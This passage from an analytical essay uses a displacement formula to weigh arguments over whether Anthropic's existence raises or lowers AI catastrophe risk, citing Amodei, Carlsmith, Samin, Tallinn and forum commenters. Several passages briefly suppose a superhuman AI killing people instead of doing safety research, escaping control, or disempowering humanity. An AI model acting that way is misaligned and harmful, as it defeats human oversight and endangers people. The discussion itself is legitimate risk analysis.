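The "calculated bet" that kouteiheika quoted from Anthropic has two premises. The first, that powerful AI is coming regardless, is about *d*. The second, that other developers would be less careful, is about *L* and *R*. On those premises alone, the lab in the base case needs *d* to be above 0.8. Counting its safety benefit as well lowers that threshold to 0.6.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the first premise more strongly. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI's progress is "inexorable", but that people can still change the order in which things are built, the uses they choose and how AI reaches society.

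The two halves of this argument are in some tension. If Anthropic can change the order in which capabilities arrive, its rivals would not have built the same things on the same dates anyway. A lab with that influence can also make a dangerous capability arrive sooner. A defender could answer that Anthropic steers through example and regulation, which needn't affect timing, but Amodei lists the order of building first.

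In the LessWrong discussion of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, one critic complained that Amodei presented inevitability as a lesson of experience without arguing for it, even though the belief is very convenient for him. The critic added that Anthropic has rarely, if ever, justified speeding up a technology that it thinks could cause human extinction. This second claim goes too far, because the company gave reasons in its 2023 essay. But Anthropic's bet depends on how other labs respond, which the essay left out, as Matuschak noted.

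By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down together. This is consistent with the bet if *d* is high for one lab and low for the industry as a whole, but it does mean that "inexorable" was too strong.

### Carlsmith's qualified yes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave his verdict on Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), after leaving the first organization and before starting at the second. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how transformative and how dangerous AI might be. He was about to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it, and he has since worked at Anthropic.

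He judged Anthropic net positive in expectation, though with less confidence than he would like. He reasoned that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that the value of doing them outweighs the company's "marginal role" in racing, acceleration and risky development.

The word "marginal" suggests that he was already subtracting what would have happened anyway. In the formula's terms, he was comparing *S* with *L* − *dR*. He gave no value for *d*, and he didn't need a high one if *S* is large enough.

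#### How much of the benefit lies in the future

A footnote lists the useful things Carlsmith had in mind. Some are things a lab can do at any time, such as researching alignment on frontier models, publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour and setting good norms for the industry. Others depend on a decision Anthropic may face later, such as switching a lot of AI labour to safety research at the right moment, supporting the right kind of pause, or "freaking out at the right time". Carlsmith wrote that he was wary of counting on any that would badly damage the company's business.

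His *S* is therefore partly a forecast of how managers will behave under pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab's routine safety work removes 1 unit of risk and that its later decisions would remove 4 more, if it makes them. With *p* as the probability that it does, the expected benefit is 1 + 4*p*, and the break-even fraction is

*d\** = (8 − 1 − 4*p*) / 10 = 0.7 − 0.4*p*

Someone who gives the managers a 75% chance of acting needs *d* to be above 0.4, and someone who gives them a 25% chance needs it to be above 0.6. So two people can read the same evidence about rivals and reach opposite verdicts because one trusts Anthropic's leaders more.

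A reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who put profit first. The reader believed that investors could not do this directly because, as of November 2024, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats. But the reader also thought a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers and then replace the board. If that is right, *p* depends on the shareholders as well as the managers.

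#### What the staff would have done instead

Carlsmith also pictured the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and felt worse about the version without it. He warned in a footnote that this exercise should include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Among the arguments that Anthropic might be net negative, he included that concentrating safety-minded people at one company could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave other institutions short of talent.

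This is a claim about the safety replacement fraction, *s*, which could exceed 1. Suppose the same people, spread across governments, nonprofits and other labs, would have removed 3 units of risk instead of 2. Then *s* is 1.5, and Anthropic's effect on safety work is a loss of 1 unit of risk reduction. The break-even fraction in the base case rises to (8 + 1) / 10 = 0.9. Carlsmith agreed that the concern was real but joined anyway, because he thought this job suited him much better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

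#### A dangerous company that lowers risk

Much of the post reads like a case against the company. Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment. He also thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). One reader called the post a full justification for not working there, but a high *L* is compatible with a negative *N*.

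Carlsmith could defend Anthropic's present work mainly by pointing to *S*, but he needs a high *d* to defend the part of its plans that involves building superintelligence. He thought that the ordinary benefits of advanced AI, such as medicine and economic growth, do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it instead. He added that people can easily misuse this reasoning when they just want to take part.

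He preferred that everyone hold back until the science is much better. He considered whether Anthropic should stop now, on the principle that a company should follow the policy it wants all companies to follow. He rejected this because some competitors say they would continue whatever the others did. A lower *d* for the group therefore matters only for the companies that would really stop together. He thought Anthropic might eventually have to drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would.

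His taking the job is weaker evidence of his view of the company than it looks, because he wrote that whether Anthropic is net positive would not decide the matter for him. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, but someone's particular work can push the other way. He thought some people he knew were right to work at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

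### A rating per dollar

In the discussion of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, one participant asked others to rate AI labs by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with −100 for the worst. A commenter replied that if an average AI company is at −100, Anthropic is at about −75. The commenter believed that Anthropic makes things worse on net "by pushing more competition", but that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone.

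These numbers can be read in two ways, which lead to different verdicts. On a gross reading, the ratings measure harm after allowing for each company's safety work but before allowing for displacement. Each dollar Anthropic spends then adds 75 units of harm (*L* − *S*), and each dollar an average rival spends adds 100 (*R*). If each dollar Anthropic spends displaces *d* dollars of an average rival's spending, the net harm per dollar is 75 − 100*d*. The break-even fraction is 0.75, so Anthropic would do good if each dollar it spent displaced more than 75 cents of that spending.

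If the ratings are net, the commenter has already allowed for displacement by comparing the world with and without each company. Anthropic then does 75 units of harm per dollar whatever *d* is, and subtracting 100*d* would count displacement twice.

It is possible to work out what the net reading implies about the companies themselves. Let *A* be the harm an average company does per dollar before displacement, and *a* the harm Anthropic does. Assume that a dollar spent by either one displaces *d* dollars at an average company. Then

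*A* − *dA* = 100

*a* − *dA* = 75

Dividing the second equation by *A*, and using the first to replace *A* on the right, gives

*a*/*A* = 0.75 + 0.25*d*

If *d* is 0.6, for example, *A* is 250 and *a* is 225, so Anthropic would be 90% as dangerous per dollar as an average company. The table shows both readings for four possible values of *d*.

| *d* | Net harm per dollar, gross reading | Net harm per dollar, net reading | Anthropic's danger relative to an average company, net reading |
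|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 95 | 75 | 70% |
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 75 | 90% |
| 0.9 | −15 | 75 | 98% |

The readings agree only when *d* is 0. At 0.9, someone who wrongly applied displacement to net ratings would conclude that Anthropic lowers risk.

The net reading fits the wording better. The commenter named competition as the reason for the harm, and competition is an effect on rivals. The question also invited a comparison of the world with and without a given lab, since the person who asked it worried that the scale would be unfair to small labs, which add one lab to the total however little they spend. If the net reading is right, a defender would have to show that the commenter misjudged how rivals respond, and couldn't answer by arguing that *d* is above 0.75.

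The −75 is also a median, and the commenter's average may have been worse. The commenter saw a significant chance, but less than 50%, that Anthropic is the worst company of all, because people who trust its partial efforts on safety may feel less need for regulation. A 30% chance that the true figure was −120 (an invented number) and a 70% chance that it was −75 would give an average of −88.5 and raise the break-even fraction on the gross reading to 0.885.

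Another participant rated every lab negative, with uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude. They liked some of Anthropic's research but thought the company did more damage than OpenAI in one respect, by giving people who fear extinction a financial reason to keep quiet and endorse its message. That harm would lower *S*, perhaps below zero, and evidence about rivals' plans would barely change the rating.

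### The charge of acceleration

A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the researchers who went on to lead Anthropic "moderate accelerationists". The essay, a self-described one-sided countercase, made two main charges: that they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 as fast as they could at OpenAI, and that they then founded a competitor. It said each step hastened advanced AI so much that nothing else the group did could make up for it.

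The author had some good evidence that *d* was low in the early years, mostly from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. After GPT-3 came out, the head of Google's AI research could not persuade the company's executives to pool its computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for the technology without a clear account of what it was for. The author guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

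This evidence bears on whether the founders should have built GPT-3, which they did before Anthropic existed. GPT-3 would exist without Anthropic, so any harm from it is part of the background risk, *B*, and cancels out. The same history suggests that *d* rose later. After ChatGPT showed there was a market, Google, Meta and Chinese companies put far more money into large models, and Anthropic released its first products after that.

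The remaining charge is that founding Anthropic sped up AI development. The essay lists products in which the company was ahead, including a model that could take in 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) at once in July 2023, when ChatGPT could take in about a third as much, and an AI agent that operated a web browser in October 2024. But it concedes that none of these was a major advance. If so, most of the acceleration must have come from rivals' responses, which means a low or negative *d*.

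How low *d* has to be depends on what Anthropic's safety work could achieve. For no amount of safety work to compensate, *L* − *dR* must exceed the largest safety benefit the lab could produce. With the base case's *L* and *R*, and an invented upper limit of 12 units on that benefit, *d* would have to be below −0.4. That is a strong claim, but it isn't absurd, because Gan's racing model implies about that value for a third lab. With an upper limit of zero, any *d* below 0.8 is enough.

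The author was close to the second position. He saw no groundbreaking safety progress from the group and doubted that anyone could ever control such systems. He also argued that whichever company came first would have trained its models to behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. That amounts to an *s* near 1 for that part of the benefit. His conclusion therefore depends at least as much on his low opinion of the safety work as on the speed-up.

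The essay also addressed an argument that early acceleration does less harm than it seems to. Some people at OpenAI worried that holding back while chips kept improving would create a "hardware overhang" of unused computing power. Someone could later use it all at once, and AI would advance more abruptly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, thought in hindsight that this effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed the extra direct work that safety researchers could have done if progress had been slower. If he is right, a month gained in 2020 did little harm or may even have helped. The essay replied that training larger models increases demand for chips, which leads manufacturers to make more of them. This objection is serious for a lab that orders many chips, because its orders create some of the overhang it claims to be using up.

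### An investor's reply

Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from Skype and invested in Anthropic's first funding round, replied to the essay on LessWrong. He accepted that it was fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he feared. But a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better to him, although he allowed that the difference might still appear.

His main reason was that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative worlds he could imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. That implies a displacement fraction near 1 for his own money, but not for the company's work, because Anthropic still exists in those worlds. His reply can justify the investment without showing that Anthropic should exist.

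If other investors would have funded the company anyway, Jaan Tallinn's money could still help by making the company behave better. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". In the formula, that would lower *L* without changing *d*. He said the plan had failed, and described people who worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem.

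Tallinn's second reason was that he spends his profits on AI safety. His shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks the world most needs his donations. This is the kind of favourable covariance that can improve an average. But he acknowledged that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, so the policy works badly if AI advances very fast. The donations count towards Anthropic's *S* only to the extent that another investment would not have paid for them.

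Another LessWrong writer, Wei Dai, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn agreed that the signal had made him hesitate. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that investors known for caring about safety helped the company recruit at first. If they did, his investment gave Anthropic help with recruiting that a venture capitalist's might not have.

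### Whether anyone can trust the company

Mikhail Samin has argued that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He complains that its leaders implied they would not push the frontier and then did. He also points out that the company committed in a 2023 essay to sounding the alarm if the evidence showed that AI was very hard to make safe. He sees no clear account of what evidence would make it stop, and its leaders have publicly sounded very optimistic. He considers its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

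This suggests that *L* is higher than the company's promises imply, because those promises may not hold, and that *S* is lower, because Anthropic may not act when it matters. It doesn't bear directly on what rivals would have done. In the earlier illustration, if Samin persuaded someone to lower *p* from 75% to 25%, their break-even fraction would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, also asked what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI would have. The question assumes full replacement with a short lag, and that both companies' systems are equally deadly. With *d* = 1, *L* = *R*, a lag of *ℓ* months and a cost of *v* for each month of earlier arrival, the net-risk formula reduces to

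*N* = *ℓv* − *S*

Anthropic then raises risk whenever its lead adds more risk than its safety benefit removes. If each month of lead adds 1 unit of risk, a benefit of 2 units would offset a two-month lead, and with no benefit any lead would raise risk. The defenders' usual reply, that others would have built the same systems anyway, therefore does not rebut Samin's argument. They have to show that Anthropic's systems would be less deadly than OpenAI's or that its safety work reduces risk.

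Samin praised some of Anthropic's research but argued that using AI to do safety research can't help. In his view, an AI more capable than people will kill them instead of doing the work, and one that isn't can't solve the problem. This leaves out systems that are useful researchers but still too weak to escape control. Carlsmith thought the best available plan was to rely on such systems or to get lucky, though he called the plan nowhere near good enough. Samin would have preferred Anthropic to support informing the public and persuading governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe.

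When told that artificial general intelligence was coming whether he liked it or not, Samin answered "Nope." He thought the companies' position depends on most people not knowing what many LessWrong users know about the danger. He was talking about stopping every lab at once, so this doesn't conflict with his assumption that OpenAI would follow if Anthropic alone stopped.

#### Replies to Samin

One commenter in Samin's thread defended alignment research against the objection that it also makes AI more capable, saying it was much more likely to save a world that would otherwise be lost than to destroy one that would otherwise survive. The commenter reasoned that if a little more alignment research were enough to produce a fatal superintelligence, humanity would probably have been doomed without it. This reasoning applies the displacement argument to the side effects of safety work, but the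 commenter didn't account for any replacement lag.

Another reader wished that Samin had made fewer claims and documented them fully, so that everyone could see which clear standard Anthropic had broken. The reader thought that a long list of weaker complaints creates a general distrust that nobody can check. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, and some of the complaints do depend on private conversations. But the absence of any stated condition for stopping would be a gap even if nothing improper was said in those conversations.

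Carlsmith also considered the complaint that Anthropic broke a commitment not to push the frontier. He saw at least some evidence that early investors had the impression of such a commitment, and wrote that a broken promise would be bad and would count against trusting Anthropic's other commitments. But he thought the company had taken costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggested that its reluctance was sincere, even though it later gave way. He regarded that as different from breaking a promise. The difference matters a good deal when judging the leaders' honesty, but less when forecasting risk, because a sincere intention that gives way to competition once may well do so again.

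Samin replied to such arguments that whether Anthropic does more good than harm is beside the point if people work there because the company misled them. A verdict on net risk does leave out honesty, but misleading recruits would also affect the estimate. People who joined only because they trusted the company's promises might otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere, which would lower *d* for talent and raise *s*.

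### Where the verdicts differ

Better evidence about what rivals would have done could change the verdict of someone who accepts Anthropic's bet, or someone who thinks its founding sped up AI. It would do much less to settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Samin, who differ mainly over how the company will behave and what its safety work is worth. The last column of the table is inferred from each person's reasons and the base case's *L* and *R*, except for the per-dollar rating, which has its own numbers.

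| Source | Displacement fraction | The lab's conduct | Value of its safety work | What the verdict needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "calculated bet" | High, because AI is coming regardless | More careful than rivals | Not part of the two premises | *d* above 0.8, or above 0.6 with *S* = 2 |
| Carlsmith | No figure | Better than some rivals, with lapses | Large, if Anthropic acts at the right time | Any *d* from 0 to 1 if *S* is above 8 |
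| Commenter who gave −75 | Anthropic increases competition | Slightly safer than average | Small, and may weaken support for regulation | Harm below *d* = 0.75 on the gross reading, at any *d* on the net reading |
| 2025 essay on acceleration | Low before ChatGPT | Less reckless than OpenAI, but still reckless | Close to none | *d* below 0.8 if *S* is 0 |
| Tallinn | Near 1 for his own money, no claim about the lab | Hoped that caring investors would improve it | Profits can pay for safety work elsewhere | No particular *d* for the lab |
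| Samin | OpenAI would follow a little later | Untrustworthy | Some great research, but not enough to matter | Harm even at *d* = 1, if *ℓv* is above *S* |
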